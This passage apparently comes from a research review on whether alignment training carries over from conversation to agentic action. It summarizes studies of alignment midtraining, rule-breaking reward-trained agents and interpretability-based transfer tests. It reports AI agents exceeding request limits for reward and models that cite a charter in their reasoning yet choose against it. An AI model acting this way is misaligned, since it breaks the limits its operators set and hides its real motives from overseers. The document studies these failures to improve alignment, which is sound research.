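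Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied when such effects break down. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading runs, and its motive could be either to choose the cheapest crew or to follow a seven-rule charter. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But if 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 percent) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

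With those 164 examples included, "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 assignments, while "follow the charter" fits only 98 percent, so a learner looking for one consistent rule should prefer the first. This is a serious problem for developers, who cannot check every training example for a conflicting motive. In conversation, both versions of the model could describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about equally often, so asking about their values would not have revealed the difference.

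In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The models learned those five with or without the documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

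Training and testing used the same task and invented world, so the change between them was much smaller than a move from conversation to action. Baines and colleagues examined behaviour and, in some models, written reasoning, but not internal mechanisms. After RL on assignments that fit both motives, one model often drew on the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

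OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about an AI choosing well, another on the same number about an AI choosing badly, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training. The researchers tested the models on situations increasingly unlike those in the documents.

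The study compared only the behaviour of the three versions. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, they scored in the expected order. In conversation, the first two usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third on every test. When they acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the models, whichever choice the fictional AI made.

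Kutasov and colleagues' better results may be due to the content of their documents, which described Claude's intended character, or to the safety training that followed. Baines and colleagues also conclude that midtraining works well alongside complete and consistent fine-tuning but cannot make up for gaps in it. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's successes are compatible with this, since they came from particular kinds of data after more obvious kinds had failed.

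### Obeying rules in unfamiliar tasks

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied agents that can earn more reward by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent completes jobs using an outside service, but it may make only a limited number of requests. Exceeding the limit lets it do more real work and earn a higher reward. Shen used RL to train one copy of a small model on the reward alone and another with a penalty for any violation. When requests were limited, the original model broke the rule and gained reward by doing so in 12.5 percent of attempts. The copy trained on reward alone did this in 70.8 percent of attempts, and the copy trained with the penalty never did.

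The effect of the penalty carried over to new wordings of the rule and to a version in which each account had its own limit. In these tests, the agent trained with the penalty committed fewer profitable violations than either the original model or the copy trained on reward alone. It also used extra requests when the rules allowed them, so it had not simply learned to make fewer requests.

Shen then changed the task's operations and rules, which Shen calls its mechanism. Shen tested two copies on allocating resources after training them only on repairing and certifying software. The copy trained on reward alone committed profitable violations in 45.2 percent of 62 attempts, compared with 27.4 percent for the copy trained with the penalty. Shen tested other copies, trained on allocation and on requests to the outside service, on tasks whose rules changed partway through. For example, an owner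 might revise a safety check after the agent had passed it, so the agent had to repeat the check before releasing its work. The penalty raised the share of these tasks completed without a violation from 53.1 to 89.1 percent.

These comparisons are with a copy whose training reward had encouraged violations, so part of each difference may come from harm done by that reward rather than from good habits carrying over. The tasks also had much in common, since all were workflows with tools and instructions that stated the rules. An agent could do well in all of them by learning to keep checking the current rules, a useful shared routine that would not help when nobody has stated a rule. Shen recorded the agents' behavior but did not examine how the model's parts produced it.

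### When a shared mechanism would justify expecting transfer

Suppose researchers find a mechanism that a model uses both in conversation and as an agent. They can expect training in conversation to improve the agent through this mechanism only if they know that the training changed it. To find out, they could copy the mechanism's activity from the trained model into the original model while the original works as an agent. If the original then behaves better, the improvement comes at least partly from that mechanism.

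The mechanism must also determine what the model chooses, not just how well it carries out the choice. The models that recalled the charter and then hired the cheapest crew had the right knowledge, but something else determined their decision, so strengthening their memory of the charter would probably not have helped. To test a mechanism's effect on choice, researchers could alter it and check whether the model now prefers a different action but can still perform both as well as before. Some of the misalignment directions in other studies do affect choices, but researchers found many of them by training models to misbehave, and they may play a smaller part in ordinary training.

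Finally, later training must leave the mechanism shared and the correction in place. A model trained for months on agentic tasks could develop a separate way of making decisions in them, and corrections made in conversation would no longer affect those decisions. De la Fuente and Conmy took models with the kind of alignment training that Li, Wichers and colleagues had used and fine-tuned them on harmless data. This could erase the aligned behaviour while leaving the models' abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better in models that had undergone midtraining, or whose alignment training had included some of the original model's own answers to unrelated questions. Researchers therefore have to repeat their checks after each stage of training. Soares's sharp left turn would test this condition most severely, because the system's concepts and options would change along with its weights.

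If each of the three conditions has an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only about 51 percent. None of the experiments on advice, specs, documents or workflows checked these conditions inside a model.

Alignment can also carry over without a shared mechanism if varied training corrects several mechanisms at once. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of their safety training, although the model never needed the tools. The model then improved faster on the blackmail test and similar tests. The additions may have strengthened a mechanism common to conversation and action, or trained a separate one that is active whenever tools are present. If they trained a separate one, a developer who gives the model a new kind of equipment, such as a robot arm, has no reason to expect the same good behaviour until someone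 has trained or tested the model with it.
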